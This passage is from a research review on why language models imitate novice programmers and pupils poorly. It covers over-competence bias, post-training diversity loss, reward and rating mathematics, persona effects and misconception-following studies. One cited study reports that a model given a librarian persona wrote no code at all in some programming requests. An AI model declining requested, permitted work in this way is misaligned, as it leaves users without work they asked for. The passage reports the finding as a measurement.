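
The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real pass rates. As before, "old" problems also occur in the training data and "new" ones do not.

| Distance in pass rate | Old problems | New problems |
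|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, code only | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, reasoning first | 0.60–0.61 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Prompted Qwen models, code only | 0.39–0.46 | 0.37–0.45 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen models, code only | 0.14–0.15 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen models, reasoning first | 0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |

On old problems, 55% of the students' submissions fail every test and 28% pass every test. A simulator that always passed every test would have a distance between 0.55 and 0.72, depending on how the remaining submissions scored. GPT-5's distance of 0.60 is in that range, although its prompt included the same sentence about a novice's mistakes as in the revised ParaStudent.

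Asking GPT-5 to reason first did not help. The team tried a free monologue and a structured version with the same three summaries that GPT-5 had written for the training data. With the structured version, the distance in lines of code between GPT-5's programs and the students' rose from 0.74 to 1.24 on old problems.

A further test suggests why. GPT-5-mini split each monologue into separate intentions and judged which of them appeared in the code. On old problems, GPT-5 carried out 97.6% of the intentions in its own monologues, but only 45.5% of them matched what the real student did next. Apparently, the monologues too often describe a competent repair.

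In one exercise, students had to write a function that applies another function, `f`, a given number of times. After the tutor told a student to apply `f` to an argument, the student wrote the faulty line `f = f(f(x))`. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's monologue contained the same line, while the prompted version's described a sensible repair. Niousha and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, and the overall difference is much smaller. On old problems, 51.8% of the best fine-tuned model's intentions matched the student's edit, compared with 49.6% for the best prompted model, with standard errors of just under one point. The reasoning greatly improved the match to the class's pass rates but improved predictions of what a particular student would do only slightly, if at all.

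### Old and new problems

On old problems, the models with ordinary fine-tuning still passed every test too often, in 40% of cases compared with the students' 28%. Adding the reasoning corrected much of this difference. On new problems, the students passed every test in 34% of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning matched the students' pass rates very closely there, and adding the reasoning made the match slightly worse. Niousha and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning left less to correct on the new problems because students succeeded more often on them.

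These results are more encouraging than those of the first ParaStudent experiments, in which the fine-tuned model failed too often on new problems. But the number of submissions implies that the new set contains only two exercises, both from the same course, so the results are weak evidence that fine-tuned models can handle unfamiliar exercises in general.

The team also examined 25 monologues from the quarter that matched the students' edits least well. In 12 cases, the student had resubmitted the same code. In 11, the student had made less use of the tutor's comment than the model predicted, and in only two, the student had made more. One student received a detailed hint about how to count the eights in a number and then resubmitted the empty function, while the model's monologue contained a plan for a largely correct solution. Some over-competence bias therefore remains after fine-tuning,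 meaning that the model still tends to perform better than the person it imitates.

### Do stronger models imitate beginners worse?

In both studies, a stronger OpenAI model matched the students' correctness less well than weaker Qwen models did. In the INSIDE study, prompted Llama 3 8B, an older model from Meta, also came close to the students' correctness, with a pass-rate distance of only 0.20. When Niousha and colleagues prompted three sizes of Qwen3 to reason first on old problems in the same study, the larger models' intentions matched the student's edit less often. The share that matched fell from 47.9% for the 8B model to 46.5% for the 14B and 44.4% for the 32B.

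Much of this pattern probably comes from weaker models failing the exercises unintentionally, as prompted Qwen seemed to do in ParaStudent. The pattern is less regular on measures that depend less on correctness. On old problems, GPT-5's programs were closer to the students' in length (a distance of 0.74) than prompted Qwen3-8B's were (1.05), and the two models were equally close in syntax-tree depth.

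Larger models sometimes do better, too. Prompted Qwen3-8B beat prompted Qwen3-4B on all three measures in the Air Force data, and Duan and colleagues found that a prompted 32B model predicted students' Java code and errors better than a 7B one.

Results in school mathematics are similarly mixed. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) told ten models to answer 631 multiple-choice questions as pupils of different abilities, and compared the simulated success rates with those of real American pupils. For the oldest pupils, the correlation was 0.74 for Gemma-2-9B, which solved 72% of all the questions when not playing a pupil, but 0.51 for Qwen2.5-32B, which solved 93%. Llama-3-8B solved 81% but had a correlation of only 0.44, so mathematical ability can't be the only factor.

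*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) also reports that larger models were no better than smaller ones at predicting which questions people find difficult. The models often answered such questions easily, and mostly still did when prompted to act as weak students.

These results support the claim that a stronger model tends to be correct too often when a prompt describes a beginner only in general terms. They do not show that it is worse at imitating beginners in every respect, or that the same happens when the prompt specifies what the beginner gets wrong.

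### Tests of newer models

More specific prompts seem to reverse the pattern. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* tested models up to GPT-5.5 as simulated primary-school pupils in mathematics and science, with prompts that listed what each pupil knew and misunderstood. The researchers took moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge and checked whether other models would make the same mistake in the same situation. More capable models generally made it less often.

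More reasoning did not consistently help, however. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the pupil's profile slightly less often on isolated questions but more often within a conversation. On the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile 61.7% of the time when it saw only the teacher's question and 90.0% of the time when its prompt included the preceding conversation. These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected cases that this model had already failed. Still, the difference suggests that testing a simulator on single questions can make it look more faithful than it would be over a series of exchanges with a tutor.

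The closest test to programming is in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026), which gave 13 models 60 questions about what a short Python program does. Each prompt named a misconception, such as the belief that Python always evaluates both sides of an `and`, and asked the model to answer as a student who held it. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fits the misconception 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%, compared with 38.3% for Qwen2.5-7B.

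Training for code may make it harder for a model to follow a misconception. Qwen3-coder-30B gave the correct answer 53.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the general-purpose Qwen3-30B. Yeltekin and Bauer found that the coding model's written reasoning began by assuming the misconception and then switched to solving the question. The effect did not hold among the 7B models, where the code-trained version followed the misconception more often than the general one, at 53.4% against 38.3%.

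Personas can also affect new models very differently. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 the persona of a research librarian and asked them to write programs. Opus's average correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67, largely because it wrote no code at all in 12 of 60 responses. GPT-5.5 never did this. A lower score under a persona is therefore not enough to show that a model is imitating someone less skilled.

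Yeltekin and Bauer's task is much easier than simulating a student's series of submissions, because the prompt states the misconception and the choices include the wrong answer. To simulate the next submission, the model has to work out what the student misunderstands, write a program that contains the mistake, and correct it no faster than the student would.

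## Why does a prompted model default to correct, concise and uniform code?

The main reason is probably post-training, in which a model learns what a good answer looks like from examples, ratings and automatic checks. Experiments show that post-training makes a model write correct programs more often and usually makes its programs more alike. They don't directly show that post-training keeps a prompted model from coding like a beginner, because the main studies of student code did not prompt a base model.

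### The missing control

Niousha and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen but did not prompt it. They could have given it a student's failed attempts and let it continue. If it had written plausible student code, that would have suggested that post-training causes the polish, whereas a correct solution would have suggested an earlier cause, perhaps the original training data, since people mostly publish code once it works.

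A 2021 result suggests that a base model would continue in the student's style at least some of the time. Codex was an early code model that OpenAI trained to continue code from public repositories, without turning it into an assistant. Its developers found that it wrote buggier code when the code in its context contained bugs. In the first ParaStudent study, by contrast, GPT-4.1 almost always followed a student's failed attempt with a working program. But GPT-4.1 is also far more capable than Codex, so post-training may not explain the whole difference.

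*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using the seven-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. The family includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The researchers generated 16 programs for each of 500 exercises from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems.

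| Olmo 3 on MBPP | Correct at first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Variety of all programs | Structural variety of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.9% | 54.0% | 0.291 | 0.927 |
| Think, after example answers | 41.0% | 53.6% | 0.081 | 0.533 |
| Think, after preference training | 40.6% | 52.8% | 0.084 | 0.611 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 58.0% | 0.089 | 0.590 |
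| The same model without its reasoning | 23.9% | 50.8% | 0.083 | 0.676 |
| Instruct, after all three stages | 37.8% | 53.2% | 0.069 | 0.693 |

The variety of all programs is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 programs for an exercise. Structural variety is 1 minus the average share of small syntax subtrees that pairs of correct programs have in common.

Post-training nearly doubled Think's success rate on the first attempt, but the share of exercises it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose much less. For Instruct, that share was slightly lower than for the base model. So the base model could already solve about as many exercises, and post-training mostly made it solve them more reliably.

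The programs also became more alike. Two correct programs by the base model shared about 7% of their subtrees, while two by Think shared about 41%. But this narrowing hardly appears on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, where structural variety was 0.590 for the base model, 0.531 for Think and 0.593 for Instruct. The base model's HumanEval results are also doubtful, because Karouzos and colleagues give its first-attempt accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

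Some of the lost variety is wrong programs that the model no longer writes. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the loss on MBPP to narrowing among correct programs and the rest to the removal of errors, although their averages for Think imply that the share from narrowing is about 65%. Most users are glad to have fewer errors, but a model simulating a student needs to make them.

Without its reasoning, Think was exactly as accurate at the first attempt as the base model, but its programs were still far less varied. Making a post-trained model fail more often therefore doesn't restore the base model's variety. Similarly, prompted Qwen in ParaStudent failed often, but its final programs each had exactly five style violations.

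These experiments used prompts that requested solutions rather than student code, and did not compare the generated programs with human ones. The base model's variety could therefore differ considerably from the variety in a real class.

Base models also give more varied answers in some tasks outside programming. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked several versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The four post-trained versions answered 7 much too often, and Meta's own version did so most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, a well-known human favourite, but its answers were much more evenly spread. Post-training seems to have exaggerated a tendency the base model already had.

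The result was less clear for sequences of ten numbers. Some of the larger post-trained versions came closer to equal frequencies than the base model did, apparently because they avoided repeating numbers, even though random sequences often contain repeats. Newer models have similar habits. According to the forum post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 answers "Wednesday" about 80% of the time when a user asks for a random weekday.

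### Example answers

Post-training usually begins with examples of good answers, and the objective is the same as in fine-tuning on student code. If none of the example solutions divides a total by the length of the wrong list, training makes that mistake less probable, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.

In Olmo 3's Think line, this stage accounts for 17.1 of the 20.2 percentage points that the model gained in first-attempt accuracy on MBPP, and for all of the net loss in variety. The two later stages slightly increased the variety of all programs.

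The *LUMOS* (2026) results for the older OLMo 2 models also suggest that example answers matter a great deal for code. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks clearly beat training on example answers in mathematics but had no consistent advantage in programming. OpenAI may have used a different mix of methods for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so each stage could have contributed differently to those models.

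Think writes code like an expert's, even though two other language models, not experts, wrote its roughly 2.3 million examples. Experts' answers would presumably also teach a model to write correct and tidy code, but the Olmo experiments do not test this.

The number of sources the examples come from seems to matter. The developers trained Instruct from the copy of Think that had completed the first stage, using answers from a wider range of sources. Across 15 tasks, this restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost. On MBPP, it restored only about 14%, and first-attempt accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.3%. Some of the recovery may come simply from training the model again.

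Training on examples can make a model's output more or less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' output was too varied before fine-tuning and other models' output was not varied enough, and fine-tuning could bring both closer to the target. This helps explain how the same procedure can produce a uniform assistant from model answers and a varied simulated class from students' homework.

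### Rewards for passing tests

In reinforcement learning for code, software runs the model's programs against test cases and converts the results into rewards, as *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes. Training then makes the rewarded programs more probable. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the output coherent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the quantity to maximise as

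average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The constant β determines how much the penalty counts. If training finds the best possible solution, then

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

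Suppose 30% of the starting model's programs for an exercise are correct. A correct program gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.25. The multiplier is exp(1/0.25) = e⁴, or about 54.6, for correct programs and e⁰ = 1 for wrong ones.

| | Share before | Share before × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 30% | 0.30 × 54.6 = 16.38 | 95.9% |
| Wrong programs | 70% | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 4.1% |

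All wrong programs have the same multiplier, so their relative proportions don't change. A mistake that occurred in 7% of the original programs would still occur in about 0.4%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, the best solution gives a nonzero probability to every answer that had one before. In theory, training makes beginners' mistakes rare but does not remove them, and a suitable prompt might bring them back.

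The formula applies to each prompt separately, which may help explain the over-competence bias of prompted models. Suppose a novice persona lowers the starting model's share of correct programs from 30% to 5%. With the same reward and β, the share after training would be 74%. To match the 12.1% pass rate of ParaStudent's students on new problems after training, the model would have to start at about 0.25%. This calculation assumes that training on ordinary coding requests affects persona prompts just as strongly, which these studies did not measure.

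### Two styles that are equally correct

Rewards for passing tests make code more correct, but in theory they don't make correct programs more alike. Suppose 20% of the original programs are correct and use a list comprehension, as the polished version of `mean_positive` does, and 10% are correct and use a clumsy loop. Training multiplies both shares by the same factor, to about 64% and 32%, so the ratio stays two to one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio.

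The ratio does change if one style gets a slightly higher reward. If both styles are equally common at first and the tidy one gets an extra 0.1, the ratio of the tidy style to the other becomes exp(0.1/β).

| β | Tidy style | Clumsy style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

In the earlier example, a small preference has only a modest effect at a β of 0.25 but nearly eliminates the clumsy style at 0.02. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, the tidy style would be more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the clumsy one. Training pushes the model in this direction, though in practice it stops long before reaching such an extreme.

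Tests alone don't reward tidy code. That reward would have to come from another source, such as human ratings, a penalty for length, or another model that grades the answers. Companies mostly don't disclose which of these they use for their chatbots, or how much weight each one gets.

In practice, training can also narrow the output when the rewards are equal, because it uses a limited number of samples and doesn't reach the ideal solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising the average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar result for planning tasks. Variety kept declining without the penalty, while models trained with it kept some variety but were less accurate on the training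 tasks.

The Olmo 3 results are milder. The developers used no such penalty, yet reinforcement learning barely changed the variety of programs on MBPP in either line. They also trained some models by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, skipping the training on example answers and preferences. The version trained longest on code solved 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model, while the structural variety of its correct programs fell only from 0.590 to 0.576. This is roughly what the formula predicts for equal rewards. But the base model's score was so low that part of the gain may come from learning to return programs in the expected format.

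GX-Chen and colleagues also found that a small change to the rewards can prevent the narrowing. They gave rarer good answers a slightly higher reward, so that all answers above a chosen quality would become equally probable. In their experiments, this improved both quality and variety. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model's output uniform, though it often does with the usual objective.

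### Human ratings

Human ratings could supply the extra reward for a conventional style. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether raters prefer typical text even when it is no more correct. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but they could differ in their rating for overall helpfulness. The team measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model gave its tokens, and then fitted the equation

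reward = true usefulness + α × log(old probability) + noise

The weight α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. A positive α means that, among equally correct answers, raters gave higher scores to the more typical ones.

Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. If two styles start at 60% and 40% and γ is 3, they end up at 77% and 23%. If γ is 11, they end up at 99% and 1%. Unlike the rewards for passing tests, this bias makes the more common of two correct styles even more common. (The fitted values of α can't go directly into this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token and not to that of a whole answer.)

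The experiment shows a bias in ratings of general assistant answers, and the mathematics shows what would follow if training optimised those ratings perfectly. Raters may have the same bias about code, and that bias may explain the style of prompted models. This is an inference, but it seems plausible because typical code has familiar names and layout and is easy to check.

West and Potts found something similar in poetry when they had human judges compare poems by the base model and two post-trained versions in small contests. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests on originality but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08).

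For code, the evidence from Olmo 3 is mixed. Preference training reduced the variety of Instruct's programs on MBPP from 0.111 to 0.073, but it increased the structural variety of correct programs from 0.683 to 0.777. The same stage raised both measures for Think. This evidence is also a poor test of human taste, because a GPT model judged some of Instruct's preference pairs.

### How AI-written code differs in style

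Comparisons of human and AI-written code give stronger evidence that AI code is concise than that it is polished. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset covering several programming languages and models, human programs were longer than AI programs and more often had several functions. One human sample had runs of blank lines, and none of the corresponding AI programs did. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that studies often find AI-written code shorter or less complex, though one found the opposite for some database queries. In ParaStudent, the prompted models' final programs on old problems were shorter or simpler than the students'.

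*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that AI-written programs were simpler than human-written ones, but were more repetitive, often contained code that did nothing, and had more serious security flaws. The apparent polish of AI-written code in a short homework exercise may therefore be partly a lack of complexity.

The studies disagree about repetition. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports more duplication in human code than in AI-generated code. Most of that duplication was between files, however, and AI-written files had slightly more repeated passages within a single file, so the two results may be compatible.

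Comparisons of how often AI and human code include comments depend heavily on the prompt. AI-written files in real repositories had more comments than human ones, whereas most AI programs in *MultiAIGCD* had none, because the researchers had told the models to leave them out. The models in *MultiAIGCD* also differ clearly in style, so there is no single AI style. None of these studies was designed to compare models with beginners, and the human code in the repositories presumably comes mostly from experienced programmers. The studies describe the models' habits but don't identify which stage of training produced them.

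### Why a higher temperature doesn't produce a beginner

Raising the sampling temperature can make a model's programs less uniform, but it does so by making improbable tokens more probable, whether or not a beginner would write them. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that after `return total/` a model gives `count` a probability of 97% and the beginner's mistake `len` 1%. It divides the remaining 2% equally among 200 tokens that make no sense there.

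| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `count` (correct) | 97% | 32% |
| `len` (a beginner's mistake) | 1% | 3% |
| Tokens that make no sense | 2% | 65% |

The mistake becomes about three times as likely, and the nonsense more than thirty times. There are usually many more ways to write nonsense than to make a plausible mistake, so most of the extra probability goes to nonsense.

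Beginners' mistakes also tend to be consistent. A student who thinks list positions start at 1 will probably write every loop in a program that way. Mistakes from random sampling don't come from such a belief. Each token depends on the text so far, so one unlikely token may lead to another, but a post-trained model may just as well return to the correct solution.

Both points are arguments from how sampling works, and the experimental evidence is indirect. Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of the base model's programs on MBPP was 0.431 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.291 at 0.6, although another sampling setting also changed. They didn't check whether the additional variety included human-like errors. West and Potts report that the post-trained models' bias in random numbers persisted after they accounted for temperature.

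### The default assistant character

A persona prompt asks a model to stop acting as its usual assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this character in the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the roles differed most.

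In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as reviewer and evaluator. The default assistant was only 3% of the range away from the reviewer and evaluator end. On the next nine components, it was much closer to the middle. The traits most similar to the assistant included "methodical" and "conscientious" for Gemma and "meticulous" for Qwen. The roles least similar to it included "fool" for Gemma and Llama and "procrastinator" for Llama.

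The subject of a conversation affects how closely a model keeps to this character. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well, and technical questions and clearly defined tasks kept it near the assistant end.

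A homework exercise is a clearly defined technical task, so the prompt for a simulated student may have opposing effects, with the persona moving the model away from the assistant and the exercise moving it back. That would fit the coding model in Yeltekin and Bauer's study, which began by assuming the student's misconception and then switched to solving the question. This explanation is an inference, since Lu and colleagues did not measure whether a model's position affects the correctness or style of its code.

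They did show that the direction influences how fully a model takes on a role. When they told Qwen it was a debugger and asked for its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. After they shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. They also found signs of the same direction in base models, where moving towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, which suggests that post-training builds on characters the base model already had.

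However, moving a model away from the assistant does not by itself produce a beginner. Alex Carter is an experienced programmer, and when the researchers shifted the activations further, the models often became theatrical or mystical.

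## Can a capable model act as though it knew less?

Beginners differ from experienced programmers mainly in what they don't know, and a persona prompt can't remove knowledge from a model's weights. To imitate a beginner's next attempt, the model has to work out from the code what the student doesn't know, avoid using its knowledge of the solution, and change only what the student would notice.

The revised version of `mean_positive` crashes if no number is positive. If the autograder reports the crash only for the empty list, a beginner might handle only that case.

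```python
def mean_positive(nums):
    if len(nums)==0:
        return 0
    total=0
    count=0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i]>0:
            total=total+nums[i]
            count=count+1
    return total/count
```

The program now passes three of the four tests. It still crashes on `[-1, -3]`, because the student thought the problem was the empty list rather than a count of zero. A prompted model that receives the same message will probably return something like the polished solution. On the simplified syntax trees, the beginner's repair takes 2 edits and the polished solution takes 7. To write the beginner's version, a model has to respond to the message without fixing the real cause.

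This helps explain why prompted models' pass rates stayed flat over a series of attempts. Students improve because they learn between attempts. A model's weights stay the same, so only the growing text in the prompt can change its next program. If the model can solve the exercise, it can usually do so at the first attempt, which leaves nothing to improve. If it can't, the autograder's message may not help. In both cases, the model would have to act out the student's progress by estimating how much the student now understands. Yuan and colleagues call the tension between a capable model and its novice role the "competence paradox", but they argue for it theoretically and did not test it.

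### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Experiments on simulated ignorance test different abilities:

- Inserting an error on request. A model might replace `>` with `>=` in `mean_positive`. One wrong program is enough, and any bug will do.
- Holding one misconception across problems. A student who believes that list positions start at 1 would loop over `range(1, len(nums)+1)` here and write `nums[1]` for the first item in the next exercise. In an exercise without lists, the belief should have no effect.
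- Losing the misconception gradually after feedback. A hint that positions start at 0 might lead the student to correct the loop but still write `nums[1]` a week later. A comment about missing spaces should change neither.

A model that can insert a bug may still be unable to act in other ways as though it knew less. Testing a tutor's hints depends mostly on how a student's misconception changes after feedback, which few studies have measured.

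### Prompting for a lower level of ability

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) reported an early sign of the problem. GPT models answered ten general-knowledge questions as many different people, each identified only by a title and surname. With one of the newer models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten, including obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same "hyper-accuracy distortion", but earlier GPT models didn't.

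Aher and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. The child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and correctly gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

They suggest that training for truthfulness may have caused the distortion. However, the models also differed in size, and the prompts for the crowd experiment didn't describe anyone as bad at general knowledge.

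Later studies specified the level of ability. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American pupils. The models answered once normally and once as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12. To compare them with real pupils, the researchers used the Rasch model, in which

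probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. The average pupil has a θ of 0, which is the 50th percentile. A model with a θ of 1 would be at the 84th percentile and would have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.

| Percentile on grade 4 questions (target: 50) | Maths, normal | Maths, as a pupil | Reading, normal | Reading, as a pupil |
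|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The persona hardly affected Llama 3.1 70B or o3-mini. Qwen2.5 7B lowered its performance far too much, and in reading it did little better than random guessing, which would put it at the 4th percentile. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to the average pupil in grade 4 maths but fell to the 12th percentile in grade 8. No combination of model and prompt worked for both subjects and all grades.

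Qwen's results show that a model can easily score low when prompted to. It is harder to score low by the right amount and to miss the questions that real pupils miss. A percentile of 50 would not show whether the model missed those questions.

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) reports similarly uneven results in maths. Low-performing personas reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and the contrast between strong and weak personas was no greater in a model with 70 billion weights than in one with 8 billion.

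### Following a stated misconception

A prompt can also state what the student gets wrong. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), Ross and Andreas used 1,857 school maths questions in which experts had linked many wrong options to particular misconceptions. For example, a student who believes the range of a list is its largest number would say the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17, although it is 27. The model received the question and the misconception and had to choose the option such a student would choose.

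| Model | Solves the question | Chooses the answer that fits the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

All four models were much worse at applying the misconception than at solving the question. But the two models that were best at solving it were also best at applying the misconception, and GPT-3.5 similarly imitated students better after training on expert solutions to the mazes. Competence is therefore not only an obstacle to imitation. In Yeltekin and Bauer's Python test, described earlier, the best models nearly always followed the stated misconception, so newer models may have closed much of this gap.

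Any choice other than the expected one counts as a failure, so the scores don't show how often a model returned to the correct answer. They also don't measure whether a model keeps to the same misconception from one question to the next.

Ross and Andreas then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate student mistakes better without using any student answers. The model invented a wrong answer, such as 17, inferred a misconception that could explain it, and applied that misconception to the question again. If this produced 17 again, the example received more weight in training. Accuracy rose modestly, from 40.8% to 44.4%, after up to four rounds of generating examples and training on them. The consistency check seems to help, since training without it produced some of the smallest gains.

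It is harder to score whether a model keeps a misconception throughout a conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* examined 130 conversations between real teachers and simulated pupils, all chosen because the pupil had broken its assigned profile at least once. In a subtraction lesson, 66.9% of these breaks involved knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. In another 12.4%, the pupil recognised its own misconception or learned something when, under its profile, it should not have.

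In a first-grade addition lesson, the shares were only 36.5% and 7.7%. Fewer than half of the breaks there came from too much competence, so a simulated pupil can also fail in other ways, such as by knowing too little.

### Losing a misconception after feedback

A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one will calculate 82 − 25 as 63. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested how models playing such pupils respond to a teacher. The comment addressed the actual misconception, addressed a different but plausible one, or just said that the answer was wrong. They then calculated a selective flip score,

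SFS = F(relevant) − ½ [F(irrelevant) + F(generic)]

where each F is the share of replies that switch to the correct answer after that kind of comment. A pupil who always switched after a relevant comment and never otherwise would score 1. A model that always switched would score 0.

| Model, on arithmetic problems | Relevant comment | Irrelevant comment | Generic comment | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
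| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.02 |

The stronger models almost always corrected the answer, whatever comment the teacher made. Asking them to consider whether the comment was relevant made little difference. In another version, the models explained the wrong answer before receiving the comment. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it at the first sign of a correction.

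However, the prompt gave only the wrong answer and did not name the misconception, so the model had to infer it. The test also did not compare the model with real pupils. The score's ideal pupil corrects the answer only after a relevant comment, but a real one told that 63 is wrong might check the subtraction and find the mistake. A success rate of 93% still seems too high for pupils with a firm misconception, though nobody knows what SFS a real class would have. The test covers only one reply to one comment, so it can't show whether a misconception fades gradually.

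Training changed the behaviour considerably. Do and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on several thousand artificial replies in which the pupil gave in only to relevant comments. Qwen's SFS rose by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a more varied set of maths questions, while Llama's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies, so both models learned its version of a stubborn pupil.

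### Knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

Role-playing games offer a simpler test of whether a model can leave information unused. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses scenes in which the model sees a fact that its character doesn't know. For example, a character who doesn't understand Spanish might overhear two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. Each scene has a twin with a different hidden fact. To allow for guessing, Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies named the twin's fact.

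Across 11 models with downloadable weights, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and from speech they couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above. When Zhang asked separately, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive, but this made no difference to what the character said.

Five of six commercial models did much better, with leak rates of 9 points or less, and GPT-6 Sol stayed at or below 1. But low rates sometimes depended on the format of the prompt. In one version of the test, rearranging the description of the scene raised Gemma 4 31B's rate from zero to 62 points. The reliable solution was to leave the hidden fact out of the prompt, which reduced the average leak to zero.

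That solution doesn't work for programming, because the knowledge of how to average a list is in the model's weights. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with survey personas, pairing obscure but real items, such as psyllium husk, with invented ones that had similar names. When the prompt said that the persona had never heard of the real item, two models were asked 96 questions each, and the persona never claimed to know it. But across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, real items with a good record were still rated 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the invented ones.

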